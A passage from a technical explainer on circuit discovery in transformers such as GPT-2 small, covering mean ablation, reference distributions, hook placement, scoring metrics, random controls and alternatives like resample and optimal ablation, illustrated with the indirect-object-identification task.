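# Finding circuits in transformers with mean ablation, attention patterns and probes of MLP activations

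## What is a circuit, and what does each of the three stages find out?

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. In transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, a common search has three stages. First, researchers replace the activations of parts of the model with their averages and note which replacements change the output. Activations are the values the model computes while it processes an input. Then researchers look at which words the important attention heads draw on. Finally, they train small classifiers, called probes, on the activations of the MLP layers to find out what information those activations contain.

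### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards but still a common test subject. A tokenizer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token. The model first turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position, and each layer then adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because the layers pass results to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

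GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A "component" here means one head or one MLP, sometimes at a single token position.

Attention heads move information between positions. At position *i*, a head gives a weight to every position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights add up to one. The head then adds a weighted sum to the residual stream at *i*:

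$$\text{head output at } i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. The table of weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's *attention pattern*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the attention pattern, which determines the positions the head takes information from, is separable from the matrices, which determine what information it takes and how it writes that information to its output.

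MLP layers work on one position at a time and transform what they find there:

$$n = g(x W_{in}), \qquad \text{MLP output} = n W_{out}$$

The function *g* is nonlinear, and the vector *n* holds the *MLP activations*, which are the values of the layer's hidden neurons. The layer typically has four times as many hidden neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The second matrix projects *n* back down to the size of the residual stream, producing the MLP output. Probes in the third stage take *n* as input.

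After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because components only add to the stream, the logits are a sum of contributions, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) show in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models*. These contributions don't fully measure each component's importance, because a head in layer 3 also changes what a head in layer 9 receives, and that indirect effect is counted as part of layer 9's contribution. This is one reason researchers intervene on the model instead of only comparing contributions.

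### The running example

Most of the ideas here are easiest to follow on one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues called this task indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and looked for the circuit behind it in GPT-2 small. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

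Their main score was the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", because softmax turns differences between logits into ratios between probabilities ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The score leaves out every other token. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so a good deal of probability went to tokens that were neither name. Leaving these out is convenient for studying how the model chooses between two names, but it means that the circuit explains only that choice, not the whole prediction.

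### What counts as a circuit

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge from each component to any later one that uses its output. The two components need not be in neighbouring layers, because what a component adds to the residual stream remains available to later layers. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads, 18% of the heads in the model. Each head matters only at particular positions in the sentence, so the circuit includes only 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over.

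The definition uses the word "claim" because finding a subgraph that works doesn't establish that it is *the* mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five models, varying only how common the input tokens were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits had different edges but appeared in the tests to perform the same computation. The researchers therefore define "circuit" operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and acknowledge that the result depends on the discovery method. *Faithfulness*, one of several criteria for a good circuit, is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model.

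*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) distinguishes circuits for a capability, which researchers test over a whole dataset, from circuits that explain the model's answer to one query. The three-stage method is designed to look for capability circuits. IOI is a distribution of sentences, and averaging over them can easily hide the effect of a component that matters in only a few.

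### What each stage can tell

Researchers use mean ablation to test whether the task depends on a component. They run the model on IOI sentences, replace the component's activation with its average over a chosen set of prompts, and measure how far the logit difference falls. A large fall is causal evidence that the task depends on the component, because they changed only that activation, but it gives little evidence of what the component does. Suppose ablating a head in layer 9 removes most of the preference for "Mary". This could happen because the head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence, lowers the logit of "John", or passes on a signal that a head in layer 10 needs.

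The attention pattern narrows this down by showing where the head gets its information. If the head puts most of its weight on "Mary" when the model is about to predict the next token, the copying explanation becomes more plausible. But the attention weights do not confirm it, because they do not show what the head takes from that position, which depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, or whether anything later in the model uses the result. All 144 heads have an attention pattern on every sentence, including heads the task does not need, so it makes sense to ablate first and read the patterns afterwards.

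MLP layers have no attention patterns, and examining their neurons one by one has limited value because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. For IOI, the property might be which of the two names occurs twice. If the probe gets this right on sentences outside its training set, the MLP activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They conclude that researchers should use probing only to generate hypotheses, which then need other tests.

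Ablation intervenes on the model's computation, while attention reading and probing only observe it. Ablation can locate a component that affects the output, but doesn't describe what that component does. Attention patterns and probes provide descriptions without establishing that the output depends on the thing described. Combining the methods helps a good deal, but can still leave that dependence uncertain. If a probe can detect "John occurs twice" in an MLP layer and ablating the layer hurts performance, the layer may still matter for some other reason, since mean ablation disturbs everything the layer does that varies from prompt to prompt.

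### Where the parts came from

All three techniques were in use before they were combined. Language researchers were training classifiers on internal representations by 2015, according to Sharkey and colleagues. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) presented these classifiers, or probes, as a general tool and demonstrated them on image classifiers. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without influencing the model. In the image network ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.

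Alain and Bengio also noted that a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier layer that feeds it. Error falls in later layers because the network gradually rearranges the information it already has into a form that a linear classifier can use. Likewise, when a probe on MLP activations fails, the information may still be there in a form that the probe cannot use.

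Head ablation has a more practical origin. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) were more interested in how many heads a model needs than in what each head does. They removed heads one at a time by setting their output to zero. In the encoder of an English-to-French translation model (the part that processes the source sentence), only 8 of 96 heads significantly changed the translation score when removed, and the score improved for half of those 8. In BERT, an earlier language model, they could prune up to 40% of the heads without noticeable harm. Reading attention patterns became popular around the same time, and Barez and colleagues recount the dispute that followed over whether attention is enough to explain a model.

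Ablation is a special case of activation patching, which means overwriting an activation during a run and measuring the effect on the output. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) class patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding which intermediate variable carries an effect. Circuit studies also drew on the residual-stream picture, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in 2021 on small models with no MLP layers. They called this omission a major weakness and reported much less success with MLPs. In 2022, circuit studies began to combine interventions on heads with close reading of attention patterns.

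### The sequence as researchers practise it

The three-stage sequence is a working practice that researchers assembled from several studies, not a method defined in a single paper. Its closest published precedent is the procedure in the IOI study. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. At each step, they used *path patching* (activation patching restricted to chosen routes from one component to another or to the logits) to identify which heads directly influenced the components they had already found. They then studied what the new heads did by examining their attention patterns and running experiments designed to test their suspected functions.

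In the first round, tracing found three heads in the later layers that contributed strongly to the correct answer. At the end of the sentence, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. This suggested that they were copying the name, so the team calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for the heads that affected where these three attended, and continued in this way back towards the input.

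Wang and colleagues' procedure, the best-known example of the practice, covers two of the three stages because it does not include probes of MLP activations. They found that the model still performed well when they ablated any single MLP layer other than the first, but failed when they ablated all the later MLP layers together. They left a closer study of the MLPs for future work.

Later reviews wrote the procedure down more formally. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out five steps:

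1. Choose a behaviour and a dataset on which the model performs it well.
2. Define the graph, meaning what counts as a node and an edge.
3. Localise the important nodes and edges, for instance by zero or mean ablation.
4. Interpret each one, often starting from its attention pattern, and test the interpretation.
5. Evaluate the circuit.

Probing is missing here too. Rai and colleagues put it in a different workflow, for testing whether a model represents a particular feature, and Sharkey and colleagues divide the work similarly. The three-stage practice combines two lines of work that the reviews mostly treat separately.

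The order of the stages is not fixed either. In Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), broad observation comes first and guides the interventions, whose results then prompt more observation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) follows the ablate-then-read order, scoring components by patching and then finding a familiar copying pattern in the attention of the selected heads. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which studies a sixteen-head transformer for particle physics, also has three stages, but they are zero ablation, path patching, and a set of tests on the finished circuit.

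Papers tend to make the work look tidier than it was. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers guess at a component's function, design an experiment and revise the guess, often several times, and they note that papers rarely make this loop explicit. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues report it more openly than most. After identifying the three heads that copy the name, they ablated all three at once as a check, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They went back to tracing and found other heads that had taken over the copying.

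## How is mean ablation done and scored?

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to check the three heads that copy the name. When researchers don't yet know which components matter, they apply it to each one in turn and compare the results.

### The procedure

1. Choose task prompts that the model handles well, and a score, such as the logit difference.
2. Choose a *reference distribution*, the set of prompts over which to take the average.
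3. Run the model on the reference prompts and store ("cache") every component's activation at every token position.
4. Average the stored activations of each component, separately for each token position.
5. Run the unaltered model on the task prompts and record the mean score.
6. Run it on the same prompts again, overwriting one component's activation with its average, and record the new mean score.
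7. Restore that component and repeat step 6 with the next one.

Later components compute their outputs from the altered residual stream in step 6, so the new score includes the component's indirect effects.

A full sweep of GPT-2 small takes 156 runs over the task prompts, one for each head and MLP. Ablating each token position separately multiplies that number by the prompt length, so the 14-token sentence about Mary and John has 2,184 combinations of component and position.

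The effect of component *c* is the mean score of the intact model minus the mean score with *c* replaced:

$$\Delta_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s(x_k) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} s(x_k \mid a_c \leftarrow \mu_c)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the task prompts, *s* is the score, $a_c$ is the component's activation, and $\mu_c$ is its average over the reference prompts. A positive effect means the ablation lowered the score. Researchers then call the component necessary for that task under that ablation and metric.

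A negative effect means that the component was lowering the score. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in GPT-2 small, which lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. An effect near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the component is unimportant, because later components can compensate for the ablated one.

There is no natural cutoff for a "large" effect. In its patching experiments, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* counts a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. This rule finds heads whose effects are unusual for the model, but would miss a contribution spread evenly over many heads.

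### Choosing the reference distribution

A component's activation on a prompt *x* is the sum of its average and a deviation from that average:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare two kinds of ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, which removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$, so it deletes information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps information that is the same in all of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders count this as an advantage in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), because researchers can study one narrow task while leaving general work such as grammar processing in place.

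Mean ablation also makes it easy to remove too little information. For IOI, averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would keep the fact that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every IOI sentence. The average would no longer single out specific names, such as "Mary" or "John", because they differ from sentence to sentence.

Suppose a head adds 5 units along some direction in the residual stream whenever the current name has occurred before, and 0 otherwise. It then adds 5 at the second "John", and at the same place in every other IOI sentence. Its average there is also 5, so replacing the activation with the average would change nothing, and the head's measured effect would be zero even if the model depended on it to rule out "John".

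Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Because no name occurs twice, the imaginary head adds 0 in every sentence, so its average is 0 and the ablation removes the full 5 units. The grammar is the same as in the IOI sentences, so the average still carries the information that a name should come next. The ablation then measures the effect on which name the model chooses, not on whether it outputs a name at all.

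The tokens averaged at each position also have to play the same role in their sentences. In the sentence about Mary and John, the tenth token is the second "John". In a sentence from another template, the tenth token might be a verb. An average over both would mix a head's activations on a name and a verb, and would resemble neither. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging only over sentences from the same template. They also used only single-token names, so that changing a name doesn't shift the words after it.

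Prompts of different lengths don't line up this way. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) propose a schema that labels stretches of text that have a similar meaning across examples, whatever their length. They built it for automated, gradient-based circuit search, but researchers could also use the labels to decide which activations to average together.

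Mean ablation is even harder to use on open-ended text. In a pilot experiment, *Thinking Sparks!* mean-ablated two sets of five heads in a small reasoning model working on competition mathematics. The paper associates one set with reasoning training, and the other set came from the base model. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50. The paper attributes this similarity to the reference distribution, since mathematics prompts vary widely in length, content and stage of reasoning, and it uses zero ablation for the main study. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot is also consistent with the two sets mattering about equally.

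The right average also depends on what is being scored. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of the same kinds of heads in two ways. For performance on tasks the model must learn from a few examples in the prompt, the researchers replace a head's activation at the last token with its average over 29 such tasks, which removes information about which task the prompt contains. For next-token prediction on 10,000 web documents, they replace the head's activation at every position with its average over ordinary text. Ordinary text varies so much that this average keeps very little information about any particular document.

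Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the same choice for patching with a single replacement prompt. For IOI, changing the names while keeping the grammar shows where the model represents the names. Changing one name so that none occurs twice shows which parts respond to the repetition. They advise small changes while exploring, to narrow down what each component responds to, and wide changes when confirming a finished circuit, so that every variable in the hypothesis changes. The same reasoning applies to mean ablation, because ablating a component can have an effect only if the reference prompts vary something it responds to.

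Researchers have not settled on one way to do ablation. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies and found that no two ablated in exactly the same way. The differences included the replacement value, the token positions, and whether the study replaced whole components or single connections. Mean ablation also requires choosing how many reference prompts to average over. With very few, the average still contains details of those particular prompts, and with only one, the average is just that prompt's activation.

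These choices can greatly change which circuit is found. In one test on a Llama model, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) switched from mean values to values from another prompt and also changed how it combined scores across prompts. The resulting circuit had almost nothing in common with the typical one.

### Where to overwrite the activation

Step 6 is easy to program incorrectly. At each position, each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers. The software places the results of a layer's 12 heads side by side in a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by one matrix, the output projection, which holds the $W_O$ of every head. The result also has 768 numbers, but each depends on all 12 heads.

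To ablate one head, researchers must overwrite its 64 numbers before the multiplication, using a hook, which is code that runs at a chosen point in the model and can change the values there. If they instead attach the hook to the attention layer's output and overwrite 64 numbers there, they alter a mixture of all 12 heads and leave most of the intended head's contribution in place. The program still runs without an error because both vectors have the same length.

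Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. The model was given four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should then output the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 heads, once with the hook after the projection and once with the hook before it. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

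Although Huang used zeros, mean ablation would fail in the same way, since the problem lies in which numbers the hook overwrites. Both *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, intervene before the projection. Averaging first and projecting afterwards is safe, because the projection is linear:

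$$\mathbb{E}[z]\,W_O = \mathbb{E}[z\,W_O]$$

where *z* is the head's 64 numbers. The same holds for an MLP layer. Replacing all its MLP activations with their averages has the same effect as replacing the MLP output with its average.

Huang's code catches the error before the sweep begins by testing that the hook changes only the chosen head's slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.

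### Choosing the score

Suppose that on an IOI sentence the intact model gives "Mary" a logit of 14.0 and "John" a logit of 10.4, a difference of 3.6. Mean-ablating one head, which we'll call the name-choosing head, changes the logits to 12.1 and 11.0. The difference falls to 1.1, so the ablation removed 2.5 of the original 3.6, or 69%.

Suppose another head raises the logits of all names equally. Replacing that head lowers both logits by 2.0, to 12.0 and 8.4, but their difference is still 3.6.

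The table compares five scores for these two ablations. The probabilities are based on the assumptions that all the other tokens together add as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a logit of 14.0, and that neither ablation changes this amount.

| Score | Intact model | Name-choosing head replaced | Name-boosting head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 14.0 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
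| Logit difference | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 49% | 12% | 12% |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.71 | −2.08 | −2.13 |
| Accuracy ("Mary" above "John") | correct | correct | correct |

The two heads look equally important when scored by the answer's logit, probability or log-probability. The logit difference distinguishes them, while accuracy doesn't change. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* recommends the logit difference for IOI partly because a head that boosts every name doesn't belong in a circuit for choosing between names.

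A component that adds a vector to the residual stream also adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components have added. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this the main argument for working with logits. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. If ablation is scored by probability, a head's measured importance therefore depends on how well the rest of the model already predicts the token.

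The logit difference is also ambiguous, because it can fall for several reasons. The correct name's logit may fall, or the wrong name's may rise. An ablation that damages the model generally may also push all logits closer together, which shrinks the difference for reasons unrelated to IOI. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the individual logits as well. In the constructed example, ablating the name-choosing head lowered the logit for "Mary" by 1.9 and raised the logit for "John" by 0.6, so the head had been both promoting "Mary" and suppressing "John", with a larger effect on "Mary".

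Each of the remaining scores loses information somewhere:

- **Logit of the answer.** Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a change in one logit means little without the others.
- **Log-probability.** This changes very little once the model is confident. If only two tokens are in play, cutting the logit difference from 10 to 6 lowers the correct token's probability from 99.995% to 99.75%. An ablation that removed 40% of the logit difference would hardly show.
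- **Probability.** It has the same problem near 100%, and another near zero. When the researchers behind *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* started from sentences with three unrelated names and restored single heads from the IOI run, the correct name began with a probability of only 0.0005. The two heads that lower its logit could push it no further down, so probability detected neither of them, while the logit difference still did.
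- **Accuracy.** Many components usually contribute to an answer. Accuracy gives all the credit to whichever one tips the result, or no credit to any of them.

Huang's experiment illustrates this last problem. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of a set of small addition problems. Accuracy could not fall on the addition problems. It could fall on the copying prompts, but removing a head could make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. Huang therefore ranked the heads by the log-probability of the correct continuation, which could rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition.

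When no pair of answers captures the behaviour, researchers can compare the whole output distribution before and after the ablation, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, did this with a two-layer transformer that predicts the next state in a random sequence. They replaced the vector on one connection at a time with its average over the batch of sequences and measured the divergence from the intact output. The drawback is that KL divergence grows with any change in the output, whether the change helps the task, harms it or has nothing to do with it.

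Scores take little compute to calculate once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest calculating several. Agreement between scores is stronger evidence than any one alone. When the scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

### Comparing the selected heads with random ones

In a model with 144 heads, some of the five with the largest effects may rank that high by chance. Removing almost any head also does some damage. A large effect should therefore be tested on prompts that weren't used to select the heads, and compared with the effect of removing randomly chosen heads.

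Huang ran both checks. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, used one half to select the five heads with the largest effects, and kept the other half for testing. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. Matching by layer matters because removing a head can do more damage in some layers than in others, whatever the task.

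On the test half, removing one of the selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and none of the 2,000 draws reached 0.412. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so chance had little effect on the selection. Huang built these controls from the single-head effects already measured, so they required no further model runs.

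These heads clearly mattered for copying, but they may have mattered for every task. Huang tested this by subtracting each set's effect on the additions from its effect on copying. The selected heads scored 0.139, so removing them also lowered the log-probability on addition by about 0.27. About 8% of random sets scored at least as high (*p* = 0.078). Huang then ran a single larger experiment with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The score fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets scored at least as high (*p* = 0.274).

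For GPT-2 small, the evidence supports the claim that these heads affect copying, but not that they are specific to it. Four of the five were in the first two layers, where a change can affect almost everything that follows. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test (*p* = 0.001), so heads selected this way don't always fail it.

This result has two limitations. Addition is an awkward comparison task because the model never gets it right, so the score only tracks changes in a very unlikely answer. Huang also zeroed heads instead of using mean ablation. Zeroing removes a head's constant output along with the information that varies, which could cause some of the general damage.

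The number of random sets used for comparison also matters. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) examined heads that attend to relevant parts of an image in a vision-language model. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads, redirected each set's attention, and measured how much the model's answer shifted with it. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets matched by layer scored between −0.34 and 0.84. With a spread this wide, the same heads can score well above or well below a single random set, depending on which one is drawn. Two earlier studies had each used only one random set.

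When Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked the heads' attention to the image, two of the selected sets did more damage than all 250 of their layer-matched random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations, which supported a firm conclusion. Their interventions change attention rather than replacing activations with averages, but both methods need many random sets for comparison.

Matching control heads by layer becomes difficult when the selection is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning steps in language models, ablated up to 512 heads at once and drew control heads from the same layers. In some late layers the selection included more than half of the heads, which left too few for a separate control set. The two sets had to overlap there, which makes any difference between them harder to see.

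Testing whether a component is specific to a task requires a comparison with other tasks, as in Huang's subtraction. A random control can't test this, however well matched it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) makes this comparison for whole sets of components, across six tasks and five models. For most tasks, ablating the task's own set reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. But ablating the set found for a different task reduced accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own set. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one of the paper's two selection methods and 5.4 with the other.

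The sets for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which explains the small gap. A researcher who ablates components on IOI alone could therefore find a set that beats every random control but consists mostly of parts the model needs for any task. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results and reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

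## When does mean ablation misjudge a component?

Even with random controls and held-out prompts to guard against chance findings, mean ablation can overstate a component's importance when the replacement value itself disrupts the model, rather than the loss of the component's contribution. It can also understate the importance of a component that the model normally uses if another can take over its role.

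### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

Mean ablation has three main alternatives. Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a different prompt. Optimal ablation replaces it with a constant trained to reduce the model's performance as little as possible.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, which is the easiest value to program but the hardest to justify. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zero ablation removes. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

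Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how far off zero can be. They study how models judge statements true or false, and pair each true statement with a false one that differs in a single attribute. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with the value $v$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

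A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 replaces the activation with the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −4, because zero is four times as far below the midpoint of 4 as the partner's value is. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the correct signal, so neither intervention removes the neuron's information.

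The mean does better here because replacing either activation with 4 gives a dose of 0. But the dose isn't 0 for every pair. If another pair has activations of 5.1 and 4.9, the same mean gives the first statement a dose of −10.

The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation can decide whether a circuit appears to exist. In May 2026 an independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" out of many, here about 16,000. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the head responsible, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences in which a token reappeared. Zero-ablating head 3 cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like evidence of a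 one-head circuit. Mean-ablating the same head raised the activation by 7%, and mean-ablating any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

The researcher cautions that the result covers one model and one layer, that the effect sizes come from a single run, and that resample ablation hasn't been tried. Head 3 may also still be involved. The averages came from the test sequences, which all contain a repeated token. If head 3 writes a constant signal whenever a token repeats, the average preserves that signal, just as averaging over IOI sentences preserves the information that a name occurs twice. Averaging over sequences without repetition would help show whether head 3 is involved.

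In other cases, zero and mean ablation agree. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. Mean ablation takes little more work than zero ablation, so it is worth running both and examining any component on which they disagree.

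### Averages that the model never produces

A component's mean output can be a value it never produces. Suppose a head writes a value $a$ along some direction, where $a$ is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half. A later MLP adds $4|a|$ to the logit difference, so it contributes 4 on every prompt. The mean of $a$ is 0, so mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 4 and the head looks important. Yet only the sign of $a$ varies between prompts, and the sign doesn't affect the logit difference.

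*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites a similar case with two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. The mean of these activations is the centre of the circle, a combination that never occurs.

Mean ablation measures the score at the average activation, while resample ablation over many prompts estimates the average of the scores:

$$s(x \mid \mathbb{E}[a]) \quad \text{versus} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[s(x \mid a)\big]$$

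The two are equal if everything after the component responds linearly to it, but MLP layers generally do not. In the example, resample ablation gives the head an effect of 0. The main argument for resample ablation is that it inserts only values that the component really produces. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a chosen prompt over zero and mean ablation, partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal activations.

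The drawback is that an activation taken from another sentence carries information about that sentence. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of whichever name it copies, and the intact logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3.6. Without the head's contribution, the difference would be 1.6. But if the replacement comes from a sentence whose correct answer is "John", the head adds 2 to "John" instead, and the difference falls to −0.4. The measured effect is 4, twice the head's contribution, because the ablation both removes the head's support for "Mary" and adds support for "John".

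Using activations from a sentence about Alice, Tom and Carol avoids the double counting, because the logit difference doesn't include any of those names. The activations still wrongly push the model towards one of the three, which would affect a score that covers the whole output. Averaging over many such prompts spreads this push over many wrong answers but doesn't remove it.

### Training the replacement value

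Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. *Deletion* is the loss of information the component carried about the prompt. *Spoofing* is harm from false information in the replacement value. The replacement value can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or produce a combination of activations that never arose in training. A measure of a component's importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

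Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are (KL divergence in the IOI experiments). Because $a$ is the same for every prompt, fixing the component at $a$ removes all the information it carried about any particular prompt. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

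By this measure, zero, mean and resample ablation can't do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the search already covers them. Resample ablation picks a constant at random for each prompt, and the average damage from random constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from these three methods is spoofing.

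They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. Their benchmark used activations from the same IOI sentence with its names changed to random, distinct ones. They consider this the best earlier measure of deletion because the two sentences share almost every token. The table's second column gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from the listed method, for the median component. The third column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the benchmark's.

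| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share | Rank correlation with benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample, from IOI sentences | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over sentences with distinct names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson attribute to spoofing about two-thirds of the damage that mean ablation does at a typical component, and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Mean ablation still ranks components about as well as resample ablation does, and clearly better than zero ablation. A mean-ablation sweep is therefore more reliable for choosing which components to study than for measuring how much each one matters.

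Optimal ablation has its own problems, starting with the need to train a constant for every component. Li and Janson also warn that the trained constant may trigger a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task. And like ablation with a mean over the task's own prompts, the method misses whatever a head writes on all of those prompts, because the least harmful constant preserves it.

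### Components with a substitute

A better replacement value doesn't help when two components do the same job. Suppose heads A and B contribute *a* and *b* to a later layer whose output cannot exceed 4:

$$\text{score} = \min(4,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 4$$

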